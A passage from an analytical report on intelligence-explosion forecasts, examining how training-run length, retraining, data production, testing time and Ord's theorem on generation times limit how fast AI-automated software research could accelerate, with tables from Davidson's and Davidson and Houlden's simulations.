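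*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a much bigger improvement on a task in which Claude models speed up the code that trains a small model. An earlier Claude model made the code about 3 times as fast, and a later one made it 52 times as fast. This is good evidence that AI systems have become better at optimising code. It doesn't suggest that a frontier run could become 52 times as fast, because a gain that large requires very inefficient starting code. Frontier developers already have strong reasons to optimise their training code, and better code can't push chips beyond their full capacity.

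Only one well-known case involves a frontier model, and its gain is the smallest. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) cite a 1 percent cut in a large language model's training time by AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms. The model was Gemini, and the saving came from making one matrix multiplication routine 23 percent faster. The overall gain was small because the routine took up only a small part of the run. On a three-month run, 1 percent saves less than a day.

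These cases show AI systems finding savings in training time, but none shows a frontier developer shortening its runs by a large factor. AlphaEvolve's gain dates from 2025, and developers rarely publish such results, so the largest savings today could be much greater.

### Whether gains survive at smaller scale

Shortening a training run on a fixed set of chips also reduces its total computation, and an efficiency gain measured on a huge run may shrink on a smaller one.

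Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI*, tested how much past gains in training efficiency depend on scale. An earlier estimate put the gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. When Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of those years, they could explain less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations from the literature contributed a further factor of less than ten. Most of the rest came from the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers, which today's language models use. The advantage of transformers grows with the amount of computation, and counting it at frontier scale raised the gain they could explain to 6,930-fold.

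To shorten a run, a developer needs the new method to match the old model with less computation. Suppose a method is ten times as efficient at full scale but loses half its advantage with each tenfold cut in computation. A run with a tenth of the computation then gets only a fivefold gain, so its model is worse than the old one. Matching the old model takes about a sixth of the original computation, so the run becomes about six times as fast instead of ten times.

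Scale dependence of this kind makes it harder to turn efficiency gains into shorter runs, but doesn't rule it out. Gundlach and colleagues found little scale dependence in many innovations other than the switch to transformers. If AI researchers mostly find improvements like those, most of the benefit should carry over to shorter runs. Much less may carry over if progress depends on rare architecture changes that help only in very large runs.

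The same problem could also reduce r, the returns to software R&D. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training computation stopped growing, which would halve r. Davidson and Houlden's central value would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating. Shorter runs on fixed chips would slow progress further, because the computation per run falls. This is a more serious obstacle to using efficiency gains to shorten runs than the limits on parallel training, which matter only once runs are much shorter.

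Smaller runs have the compensating advantage that realistic experiments need less computation. Whitfill and Wu estimate two models of AI research from company data for 2014 to 2024. In one, researchers can readily replace computation with more thought. In the other, progress depends on the number of experiments close to the size of a frontier run, and extra thought can't replace them. If the second model is right, a developer that cuts the computation in its training runs to a third can run three times as many of these experiments per month on the same research chips. Davidson's rule leaves out this benefit. Whitfill and Wu don't know which model is correct, and their data cover only four companies.

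### Producing data and testing models

A generation also includes work before and after the training run. Some of this work speeds up as AI research does, but a more efficient training method does not by itself shorten any of it.

Producing data may become the largest of these tasks. Forethought considers it plausible that much of the measured progress in training efficiency came from better data. Developers have filtered text from the internet, paid experts to demonstrate their work and turned existing software into exercises for reinforcement learning. All these methods draw on human knowledge. Once AI systems surpass human experts, they have to create better examples themselves, for instance by thinking for a long time about each one. This uses time on the same chips that do the research and training. If better data lets a run use fewer tokens, it may just shift computation from training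 to preparing the data.

New training methods also create a need for new training data. Today's models understand the transformer well because their training data contain a vast number of articles, tutorials and programs about it. No such material exists for a technique that AI has just invented. AI systems could write it, but a few papers would not be enough, since current models need many varied examples to learn a concept well. Until models learn more efficiently, a new technique could make the next generation worse at AI research in some respects.

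Forethought expects these problems to slow an explosion without preventing acceleration, because they make every generation harder by about the same amount. If each generation takes 80 percent as long as the one before, the total time is five times the length of the first generation. If data production makes every generation 50 percent longer, the total rises to 7.5 times the first generation's original length, but each generation still takes 80 percent as long as the last. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion. It also notes that data in many areas have already approached the level of top human experts, perhaps without any slowdown, which would suggest a small effect.

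The argument works if AI systems produce data faster as they improve. That is plausible for AI research, where the exercises are programs and experiments inside a data centre. It fails for data that take a fixed time to collect, such as the results of long experiments or the judgments of human experts.

Some of the time spent on testing is similarly fixed. A developer needs to know whether a new model does research well and whether it is safe to give it control of the cluster. AI systems can run many tests in parallel and analyse the results quickly, and testing can begin on unfinished versions of the model. But people may want time to examine the results, and some faults appear only after a model has worked on a long project. If testing takes two weeks per generation, it takes up 19 percent of the combined training and testing time when runs last 60 days, and 68 percent when they last 6.7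 days. Halving the 6.7-day runs would save just over three days, so a developer in a hurry would save more time by cutting the tests.

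## Simulations with and without retraining

Davidson's N + 1 rule assumes that training runs have already become short by the time AI takes over the research. In the same Forethought note, he simulates a less favourable case, in which software progress suddenly becomes ten times as fast as today while a training run still takes 100 days. Retraining then makes the explosion take about three times as long, instead of 20 percent longer.

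### A first run of 100 days

In Davidson's spreadsheet, a developer has just trained the first AI that can do all AI research. The run took 100 days and 10^29 arithmetic operations, so the cluster performs 10^27 operations a day. From then on, half of the cluster looks for better algorithms and the other half keeps training the AI. The loop works like this:

1. Research makes the training algorithms more efficient, so each further operation of training counts for more.
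2. Further training adds to the AI's cumulative effective training compute, which is the sum of all operations so far, each weighted by the efficiency of the algorithms at the time.
3. The AI workforce becomes more productive in proportion to that sum.
4. A more productive workforce finds the next improvements sooner.

The start is slow because the first 100 days of training outweigh anything the developer can add in a few weeks. In 60 days, half the cluster performs 3 × 10^28 operations, less than a third of the original run. The algorithms become four times as efficient over those 60 days, so the new operations count about double on average, and the total rises by 60 percent. Davidson gives the totals for three dates. The last column follows from them by arithmetic:

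| Days after the first run | Effective training compute (operations) | Compared with the first model | Weight of each new operation since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^29 | 1 | |
| 60 | 1.6 × 10^29 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 100 | 2.5 × 10^29 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 200 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 13 | 21 |

Davidson writes that the AI is more than three times as productive after 100 days and 100 times as productive after 200, but his table gives 2.5 and 13. The table is more believable. For a hundredfold gain by day 200, each operation in the second hundred days would have to count almost 200 times on average, and on day 60 each counted only four times.

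### Months to infinity

For comparison, Davidson built a second spreadsheet without retraining, in which the whole cluster does research and every discovery immediately improves the AI workforce. Both spreadsheets give the time until AI ability becomes infinite in the mathematical model. He varied N (the number of software doublings before the pace of software progress doubles) and the initial doubling time, and repeated most of the cases with a first run of 30 days. The last column, calculated for this report, applies the N + 1 rule to his results without retraining.

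| N | Initial software doubling time (months) | Without retraining (months) | With retraining, 100-day first run | With retraining, 30-day first run | N + 1 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 | 8 | 27 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 5 | 16 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 3 | 10 | | 4 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 2 |

With a 100-day first training run, retraining multiplies the length of the explosion by three or slightly more in every row. With a 30-day first run, it multiplies the length by about two, or by 2.5 in the most aggressive case. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs have already become shorter by the time it starts or AI improves a lot in ways that don't require retraining.

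The second condition matters because the spreadsheet with retraining counts only gains from training. It leaves out better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running the same model, which all take effect immediately and are better modeled by the spreadsheet without retraining. A real explosion would have both kinds of gains, so its length should fall between the values in the two columns.

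### Why the delay exceeds 20 percent

Davidson attributes the gap to the length of the first training run. Under the rule, a run that takes 100 days now would take about 10 days once software progress is ten times as fast as today. Even the 30-day version of the spreadsheet therefore starts with runs three times as long as the rule implies.

The rule therefore moves part of the delay to before full automation. Cutting a run from 100 days to 10 takes 3.3 doublings of training efficiency, which developers would have to achieve before full automation and couldn't use for anything else. That would delay the start of the explosion, but the 20 percent doesn't include this delay.

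Another part of the gap comes from how the spreadsheet divides the chips, which Davidson doesn't mention in his explanation. By his figures, the whole cluster would double cumulative research in about 30 days, and half the cluster would need about 60. Taken at face value, halving the research effort doubles the length of the explosion before any delay from training. The total slowdown in the 30-day case is hardly larger than that. Davidson keeps the split even throughout, and a developer who chose it more carefully might lose less time.

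### Training that never starts over

The developer in Davidson's spreadsheet never trains a new model from scratch, although Davidson calls the process continuous retraining. New training adds to the old, so the developer always keeps the benefit of the first 10^29 operations, which a developer who restarted from random weights would lose.

Suppose that on day 60 the developer discards the old weights and starts training a new model with algorithms that are four times as efficient. Half the cluster then adds 2 × 10^27 effective operations a day, and the new model needs 50 days to catch up with the original one. Until day 110, the AI researchers have only the improvements they gained before the restart. If the developer instead continues training the old model, their productivity more than doubles by day 100.

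For any share of the chips, continued training in this model does at least as well as a restart, because it adds the same new training and keeps the earlier training. The spreadsheet therefore gives a lower bound on the delay if every generation must be trained from scratch. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote *Estimating Idea Production*, built a version of the model with training from scratch. Davidson mentions it but does not report its result.

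The bound depends on the assumption that developers can apply any new algorithm to existing weights. This is reasonable for better data or a better way of updating the weights. But a new network architecture usually can't reuse the old weights directly, so a developer who adopts one may have to train a new model from scratch.

### A simulation with random inputs

A few months later, Davidson and Houlden simulated a software intelligence explosion with the growth equation and a limit on how good software can get. They ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws random values for the uncertain inputs many times and counts how often each outcome occurs. It has four main inputs:

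| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of software progress at full automation | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software R&D (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Effect of AI labour on the pace of research (p, or λα) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software (orders of magnitude) | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Every doubling within the range is equally likely for the first three inputs, and every value is equally likely for the last. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so a speed-up of 8 means it initially doubles every 11 days.

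They define full automation as AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Surveys of AI researchers and a simple growth model suggested that such AI would make software progress 10 to 28 times faster. They chose a lower central estimate of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

The middle value of r comes from a chain of adjustments. In image recognition, training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for every doubling of the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden double this figure because more efficient training also produces a more capable model, then raise it to 4 to include post-training. They lower it to 3 because computation for experiments stops growing, and to 1.7 because researchers will no longer keep getting larger clusters that nobody has optimised for yet. Progress made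 before full automation brings it down to 1.2. Several of these adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* criticises claims of this kind for relying on weak data and misspecified models, and recommends targeted experiments.

### How far software could improve

Davidson and Houlden estimate how far software is from its limits in two steps. They first estimate the gap between the AI's learning and human learning, then the gap between human learning and the best learning possible.

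One estimate puts the brain's computation at 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 operations over 30 years of learning. If the first AI to automate AI research takes 10^28 operations to train, it learns 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. Allowing for uncertainty, this gap accounts for 2 to 6 orders of magnitude of the total room for improvement.

For the rest, they list ways in which learning could be more efficient than a human lifetime:

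| Source of improvement | Gain (factor) |
|---|---|
| More data for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 |
| A larger share of data relevant to the task | 3 to 10 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the traits of the ablest people | 3 to 10 |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Direct exchange of information between copies | 3 to 10 |

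The largest gain rests on a comparison with language models, which train best on about 20 tokens per parameter. The brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 data points in 30 years, assuming one per second. By the standards of a language model, it is far too large for its data. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may follow quite different rules.

Multiplying the factors gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. They reduce the top of the range to 10 in case some factors overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude from the first step gives a total of 6 to 16. Since effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, they treat this as 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. The largest measured gain they cite is far smaller, a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2.

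The 6 to 16 orders of magnitude describe how much better an AI could get with a fixed amount of training computation. Davidson and Houlden write in their notes that there may be much less room to reduce the computation needed to train an equally good AI, since no method could train a human-level system with the computation GPT-4 uses to produce one token. Shortening training runs on fixed chips requires this kind of reduction, so developers might run out of ways to shorten runs long before they run out of ways to improve the AI.

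### Adding retraining to the simulation

Without retraining, each software doubling takes 2^x times as long as the one before, where

x = p(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, x is negative and doublings get faster. The value of r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit, so every explosion eventually slows down. To include retraining, Davidson and Houlden apply the N + 1 rule by replacing x with

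x / (1 + |x|)

where |x| is the size of x without its sign. The published derivation contains a slip. It equates x with 1/N and treats positive values as acceleration, although x is negative when progress accelerates. Taken literally, an intermediate formula would reduce N by one instead of raising it. The absolute value in the final formula corrects this.

With the middle values, x is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1), or −0.05, which gives an N of 20. The new exponent is −0.05/1.05, or −0.048, and N becomes 21. The actual effect is even smaller, because there is very little acceleration for retraining to slow. The value of r falls from 1.2 to 1 after only a sixth of the distance to the limit. The pace rises by about a third up to that point and then declines.

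The N of 5 that Davidson uses elsewhere comes from an r of 2.5, which he and Houlden describe as close to the median of the cases in which progress accelerates. Under their own range for r, however, the median of those cases is about 1.9, which gives an N of 7.

The table shows how often the simulation produced at least three or ten years of progress at the recent overall rate:

| Progress | Within one year, without retraining | Within one year, with retraining | Within four months, without | Within four months, with |
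|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 56% | 57% | 41% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 17% | 19% | 12% | 14% |

The differences are very small. In the paper's main results, the one-year figures for the simulation without retraining are 57 and 18 percent instead of 56 and 17, so a one-point change isn't meaningful.

The one-year results are also a weak test of retraining because they depend heavily on the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so three years of overall progress equal six years of software progress. An initial speed-up of 6 produces that much in a year without any acceleration, and 60 percent of the draws start at least that fast. Ten years of overall progress require a speed-up of 20, and 17 percent of the draws start at or above that. Both shares are close to the simulation's results, though some draws that start fast slow down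 and some that start slower accelerate.

Acceleration matters more over four months. To make ten years of progress in that time, software would have to advance on average 60 times as fast as it does today, and no draw starts above 32 times. Every case in that cell of the table therefore depends on acceleration, yet retraining seems to make such cases slightly more common.

### Why retraining seems to help

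The new formula slows acceleration, but it also slows the later decline. Davidson and Houlden argue that if developers shorten their runs when progress speeds up, they can lengthen them again when it slows, and longer runs produce better models. The effect is small while r is high and very large near the limit. With p at 0.3, each doubling takes this much of the time of the one before:

| r | Without retraining | With retraining |
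|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 86% | 88% |
| 1.2 | 97% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 115% | 112% |
| 0.2 | 230% | 146% |
| 0.1 | 650% | 166% |

With retraining, a doubling can never take more than twice as long as the previous one, whereas the last few doublings can take longer than all the others together if retraining is left out.

An example shows how the two effects offset each other. Take an r of 2.4 and the middle values of the other inputs. Ten years of overall progress correspond to 80 software doublings, and the limit is 88 doublings away. Working through the published procedure gives:

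| | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|
| First 40 doublings | 106 days | 122 days |
| Next 40 doublings | 63 days | 47 days |
| The 81st doubling | 39 days | 12 days |

Retraining delays the first half by 15 percent, but the second half recovers the lost time. Cases with a somewhat nearer limit reach ten years of progress sooner with retraining than without it, which is why the largest jumps become more common.

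The late advantage is doubtful because the simulation applies the benefit of a longer training run immediately, even though a longer run takes longer to finish. The early delay matters more to whether retraining prevents a rapid takeoff, because most of the acceleration happens in the early half.

### What the simulation counts as progress

The simulation accounts for retraining only by changing how long each software doubling takes. Every doubling still raises the level of software and counts as progress, even if developers use it to shorten training runs, which doesn't make the AI more capable.

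The error is modest. The number of doublings used to shorten training runs equals the number of times the pace has doubled. In the example with an r of 2.4, the pace peaks at 36 times its initial level after about 52 doublings, so roughly five doublings have gone into shorter runs. Those five equal about eight months of progress at the recent overall rate, and developers recover most of that progress later, when runs lengthen again. The more serious problem is that a run that took a month at the start would take less than a day at the peak.

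The simulation also has no initial waiting time. Davidson and Houlden write that their estimate of the initial speed-up already accounts for training, but they give no separate figure for training's effect. If software progress is 8 times as fast as today, training efficiency doubles about every 23 days, and the formula for the best run length gives about a month. If full automation arrives while training runs still take three months, the first months would look more like Davidson's spreadsheet, and the chances of a large jump within four months would fall the most.

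Davidson and Houlden simulate gradual automation, in which the speed-up builds over five years, separately from retraining. In this variant, the chance of ten years of progress within one year rises to 32 percent. They attribute the increase to higher values of r and a more distant limit, which they chose because this simulation starts earlier, when software is less advanced.

### Objections from readers

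When Davidson posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that readers would mistake the formal presentation of Davidson and Houlden's estimates for evidence about the size of an explosion. The commenter saw no evidence in the paper about the limits of software, which largely determine that size, and criticised the paper's stated aim of evaluating "exactly how dramatic" an explosion would be.

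Davidson removed the word "exactly". He said he had asked various people how learning could become more efficient than in the brain and how large they thought the gains would be. He agreed that he should have stressed the uncertainty more, but maintained that the exercise provides some information, because he could have found no large improvements and instead found several. He also accepted that the range should be much wider, with more probability on very dramatic explosions.

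With a wider range, retraining would lower the odds of a large jump instead of slightly raising them. If the limit is much further away, r stays high for longer, and more of the progress happens while training runs are getting shorter. The recovery that cancels the delay in the simulation would then come too late to affect the first ten years of progress.

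## How quickly generation times must fall

Davidson's rule lets training runs get shorter for as long as progress speeds up. Ord studies what happens to an explosion if they can't keep getting shorter. His central quantity is the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one AI system to the improved one that replaces it in research, including research, training and testing. Ord proves that growth can be singular, rising to infinity at a finite date, only if generation times fall towards zero quickly enough. He expects them to reach a minimum instead, so the practical question is how much that would weaken an explosion.

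### Growth in continuous time

Models of an intelligence explosion usually take the form

dA/dt = f(A)

where A is some measure of AI capability and f describes how the pace of improvement depends on it. In the growth equation with a fixed set of chips, f is a power of A. If that power is above 1, growth is singular, so in this model any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date.

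If capability A grows at a rate f(A), raising it by a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the integral of 1/f(A), which is the time needed to reach infinite capability. Growth is singular when this integral is finite. For f(A) = A², starting from A = 1, the integral equals one unit of time. For f(A) = A log A, it is infinite, even though A log A grows faster than A. Capability then follows a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially.

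Ord suggests that A log A could describe A researchers who each contribute in proportion to log A because they benefit slightly from one another's work. He considers this a narrow case, since it could easily no longer hold if researchers duplicate effort or face harder problems.

### Growth in steps

Each pass through a real feedback loop takes time. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps of that length, and a continuous equation describes it well enough. In AI development, the steps can last months.

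If n counts the turns of the loop, the stepwise version of the equation is

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

With f(A) = A² and a starting value of 1, A takes the values 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. A grows extremely fast but is finite after every step. If each step takes one unit of time, the continuous version reaches infinity at time 1, when the stepwise version first increases, from 1 to 2.

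To connect steps with dates, Ord gives the nth turn its own duration, T_n. His theorem says that growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + ... add up to a finite total.
- The improvements in A add up to infinity.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If the improvements have a finite total, A never rises above a fixed level, however many generations there are. If the generation times have a finite total and the improvements have an infinite one, infinitely many generations finish by a finite date, and together they take A past every level.

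The table shows three ways in which generation times could develop from a first generation of 90 days:

| Generation time | 10th generation (days) | First 10 generations (days) | First 100 generations (days) | All generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90 days | 90 | 900 | 9,000 | Infinite |
| 90/n days | 9 | 264 | 467 | Infinite |
| 10 percent shorter each time | 35 | 586 | 900 | 900 days |

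A constant generation time never allows singular growth. Nor does a generation time of 90/n days for the nth generation, even though it approaches zero. The third and fourth generations together take at least 45 days, as do the next four, the next eight and so on, so the total time grows without limit. Starting from 90 days, a 10 percent cut per generation is enough, because the total is then 90/(1 − 0.9), or 900 days.

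The 90/n schedule is nevertheless faster for a very long time. By day 900 it has completed more than 12,000 generations, the last of which take about ten minutes each. It fails Ord's condition only because of how it behaves after day 900.

### How little the size of each improvement matters

The theorem allows the improvements to stay the same size or even shrink, as long as their total is infinite. Ord gives two extreme examples. In the first, each generation multiplies A by 2^A, but generation times fall only as 1/n, so growth isn't singular. In the second, the nth generation adds just 1/n to A, but generation times fall as 1/n^1.01, so growth is singular.

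The result looks less important once these cases are given dates, because ruling out a singularity doesn't rule out fast growth. Suppose both cases start at A = 1 with a generation of 90 days. In the case without a singularity, A has 620 digits after four generations, which take less than 190 days in total. In the singular case, A reaches infinity after about 25 years, but it has risen by only about 165 by year 20.

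### Forerunners

Ideas about ever shorter generations go back at least four decades. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, applied them to hardware. The cost of computing power was halving about every four years, and he assumed that the pace of this improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the halving time would itself halve, to two years. With the letter for one constant changed, his equations are:

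dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = k c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, relative to its original size. x is the computing power that a dollar buys, R is the rate of spending on AI, and k is a constant that makes x double every four years when c is 1. More researchers make computers cheaper, and when computers are cheaper, the same spending buys more artificial researchers.

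For any positive R, c goes to infinity at a finite date. Solomonoff considered a point at which machines equal to the whole human community would cost $100 million. If people then spent $10 million a year on them, c would reach infinity in about 11 years. With ten times the spending, it would do so within five years. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, and predicted a growth factor of at least 100 over the 11 years.

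Ord describes a simpler version of this model. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years and also doubles the speed of the artificial researchers, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into four years. Neither the equations nor the simpler version includes a fixed time for building the new computers.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, explored how weak the feedback could be and still produce a singularity. In his model, computers add to the world's knowledge, W, at a rate that depends on their total power. If power grows in proportion to W, knowledge grows exponentially, and if power grows as W², knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date. He found the cases between W and W² too hard to analyse.

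Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that a growth rate proportional to any power of x above 1 gives a singularity, though a power close to 1 delays it. A growth rate of x(1 + log x) gives double exponential growth and no singularity. Squaring the logarithmic factor brings the singularity back. Multiplying instead by a further factor containing a logarithm of a logarithm gives triple exponential growth, and more deeply nested factors continue the pattern.

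Ord's condition on generation times has the same boundary. For large n, T_n = 1/n, 1/(n log n) and 1/(n log n log log n) all fall too slowly, but each would fall fast enough if the last factor in its denominator were raised to a power even slightly above 1.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil objected to the singular versions. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, quotes his argument that a network's value to each user grows only with the logarithm of its size. The total value for n users is then n log n, which leads to double exponential growth. Kurzweil also rejected anything faster because he found infinite information too implausible. Sandberg replies in effect that a model that breaks down near its singularity can still describe the growth leading up to it. Theories of gravity also contain singularities, which mark the limits of where the theories apply. He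 judges a growth model mainly by how well it fits before that point.

### Why falling doubling times can mislead

Forecasts of an explosion often track the doubling time of AI capability or software, which depends on both the length of a generation and the size of its improvement. For example, a loop that doubles capability every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds.

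In the following example, two developers could report identical doubling times for each generation:

| Generation | Doubling time of both (days) | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 1 doubling in 90 days | 1 doubling in 90 days |
| 2 | 45 | 2 doublings in 90 days | 1 doubling in 45 days |
| 3 | 22.5 | 4 doublings in 90 days | 1 doubling in 22.5 days |
| 4 | 11.25 | 8 doublings in 90 days | 1 doubling in 11.25 days |

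If the patterns continue, developer B reaches infinity on day 180, but developer A never does because only about four generations fit into a year. Ord therefore treats a doubling time that falls towards zero as evidence of growth faster than exponential, but not of singular growth.

The comparison changes if developer B can't make generations shorter than seven days. By day 360, B has made 31 doublings and A has made 15. By day 540, B has made 57, but A has overtaken it with 63. Larger jumps can therefore substitute for shorter generations, if a single generation of research can produce 16 or 32 doublings.

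### What a floor does

If every generation takes at least some minimum time, growth cannot be singular, because the loop can run no faster than if each generation took exactly that minimum. Physical limits on splitting up a training run could impose such a minimum, as could testing that takes a fixed time.

Ord expects a floor to divide an explosion into phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
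2. AI systems take over more of the work and generation times fall. The growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Generation times reach the floor. If each generation improves capability by the same factor, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and the curve levels off.

Growth in the third phase is exponential because each generation is assumed to improve software by the same factor. If each generation instead added the same amount, growth at the floor would be linear. But with r above 1, the growth equation makes each jump larger than the last, even at a fixed generation time. If r stays constant, the total number of software doublings eventually rises by a factor of about r per generation (about 20 percent at r = 1.2), which makes growth doubly exponential. Growth could therefore keep accelerating at the floor until r falls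 below 1.

The ceiling might also be well below the best possible intelligence. Ord mentions the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. He adds that a system might stall even earlier because of weaknesses in the AI that started the process, or because it becomes too large and complex to improve.

### How much singularity matters before the ceiling

A ceiling on capability violates the theorem's condition on improvements, so no process with a ceiling is singular in the strict sense. A forecast depends instead on whether generation times stop falling before software gets close to its limits.

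Davidson and Houlden's range for the distance to those limits, 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, amounts to about 20 to 53 doublings. Suppose that the first generation takes 90 days, each later one takes 10 percent less time until it reaches the floor, and each one doubles the level of software. The table gives the days needed to reach a near, middle or distant limit:

| Shortest possible generation | 20 doublings | 37 doublings | 53 doublings |
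|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days (no shortening) | 1,800 | 3,330 | 4,770 |
| 30 days | 888 | 1,398 | 1,878 |
| 7 days | 791 | 919 | 1,031 |
| 1 day | 791 | 882 | 900 |
| No floor | 791 | 882 | 897 |

Only the bottom row would reach a singularity if software had no limits. A one-day floor on generation time removes the singularity but delays reaching the most distant limit by just three days. A seven-day floor delays it by 15 percent and has no effect on the nearest limit, because software reaches that limit before generation times fall to seven days. A 30-day floor has a much larger effect, and if generation times don't shorten at all, reaching a limit takes between five and thirteen years.

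If every week of research produced a doubling, a developer with seven-day generations from the start would make 52 doublings a year and reach the limits in 20 to 53 weeks. Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate is that a doubling would take 11 days just after full automation, so at that stage the research would constrain progress more than the seven-day generations would.

Larger gains require even fewer generations. A thirty-fold gain per generation uses up 6 to 16 orders of magnitude in about 4 to 11 generations. With a seven-day floor, the training runs in Eth and Davidson's thirty-fold example would shorten only twice, from 60 days to 20 and then to 7. Four gains would take 101 days of training and eleven would take 150, compared with about 90 in either case without the floor.

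An explosion on this scale therefore requires generation times to shorten only a limited number of times. Ord's theorem is a strong argument against taking the infinity in continuous models literally. As an argument that retraining keeps progress slow, it works only if the minimum generation time is long, on the order of months, and each generation's improvement is small.

Ord doesn't claim that ruling out singular growth would make the process safe. If AI sped up the current curve tenfold without changing its shape, a year would bring a decade of progress. However, he doubts that a large acceleration will happen. Wiblin (2026) summarises a July interview in which Ord said that AI improving AI probably won't start an intelligence explosion.

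### Overlapping generations and several loops

Ord's paper appeared in August 2026 and seems to have no published reply yet. An obvious objection, part of which he raises himself, is that AI development may not have a single generation time.

The development of successive models can overlap. Suppose a developer releases a model every 30 days, but each takes 90 days to develop. Research by a model released today can first contribute to the model released 90 days from now, so improvements compound only about four times a year, despite twelve releases. Ord borrows the term "generation time" from fields such as population biology, where it means the average age of parents when their children are born. By that definition, the generation time in this example is 90 days, not 30.

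Overlap doesn't make singular growth possible by itself. Ord also considers an equation in which the pace of progress depends on capability a fixed time T earlier:

dA/dt = f(A(t − T))

Growth during the next T days then depends only on past values of A, which are all finite. A is therefore still finite at the end of those days, and the same reasoning applies to each later period of T days. So singular growth again requires the delay to shrink towards zero fast enough.

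The many feedback loops in AI development are a harder complication. Ord estimates that one turn takes seconds for a better scaffold, months for better pretraining and decades for a new way of printing chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* similarly distinguishes loops through software, chip technology and chip production, with delays shortest in software and longest in production, which requires new factories. Keeping hardware constant removes the slowest loops, but the software loop still contains faster ones, some of which have no clear generations.

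How much this matters depends on how far the fast loops can go without a new base model. Ord expects scaffold improvements around an unchanged model to run out quickly. In that case the fast loops would add a limited gain after each new model, and pretraining would still determine the pace. For example, if each generation already produces one doubling and the fast loops add another, reaching the limits would take half as many pretraining runs. If a faster loop could continue much further on its own, the length of a pretraining run would be a poor guide to the speed of the explosion.

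### What measurements could reveal

Suppose a measure of AI capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten points a month, capability grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than exponential but finite at every date. A modeller who assumed a power law might instead conclude from the same three months that a singularity was approaching.

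Both of Ord's conditions depend on what happens over infinitely many generations, so no finite record can show whether they hold. Generation times could fall by 10 percent for years and then stop at a floor, or stay constant for years and then start to fall. Ord accepts returns above 1 over some range as limited evidence for an explosion. Near the boundary, tiny differences in the returns change the outcome, but measurements of AI capability are rough and noisy.

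The choice of measure can also mislead. Exponential growth becomes linear on a logarithmic scale, so whether progress is faster than exponential depends on the scale. Switching to a logarithmic scale doesn't change whether progress is singular, because a quantity and its logarithm go to infinity together. But some measures can go to infinity without unlimited capability. Ord's example is the time horizon used by the research organisation METR, the length of task an AI system can complete with a given reliability. The time horizon would become infinite if a system never failed at the kinds of tasks tested, even though its success rate would only reach 100 percent and it might still be unable to do other kinds of work.

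Ord therefore wants developers to track generation times directly. He suggests governments could require frontier companies to report them, especially for pretraining and for post-training by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Release dates alone would not be enough, because overlapping projects can produce frequent releases even when each generation takes months. A useful report would give the time from when a model starts contributing to research to when a successor that benefited from its work starts contributing too.

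## Improving a trained model instead of training a new one

Developers can also keep updating the weights of a trained model. The developer in Davidson's spreadsheet does this, but the AI there improves only in proportion to its total effective training compute, so a little more training improves it only slightly. If a few days of well-chosen training could improve a model as much as a new pretraining run does, the length of pretraining would matter far less.

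### Carrying old weights into a new model

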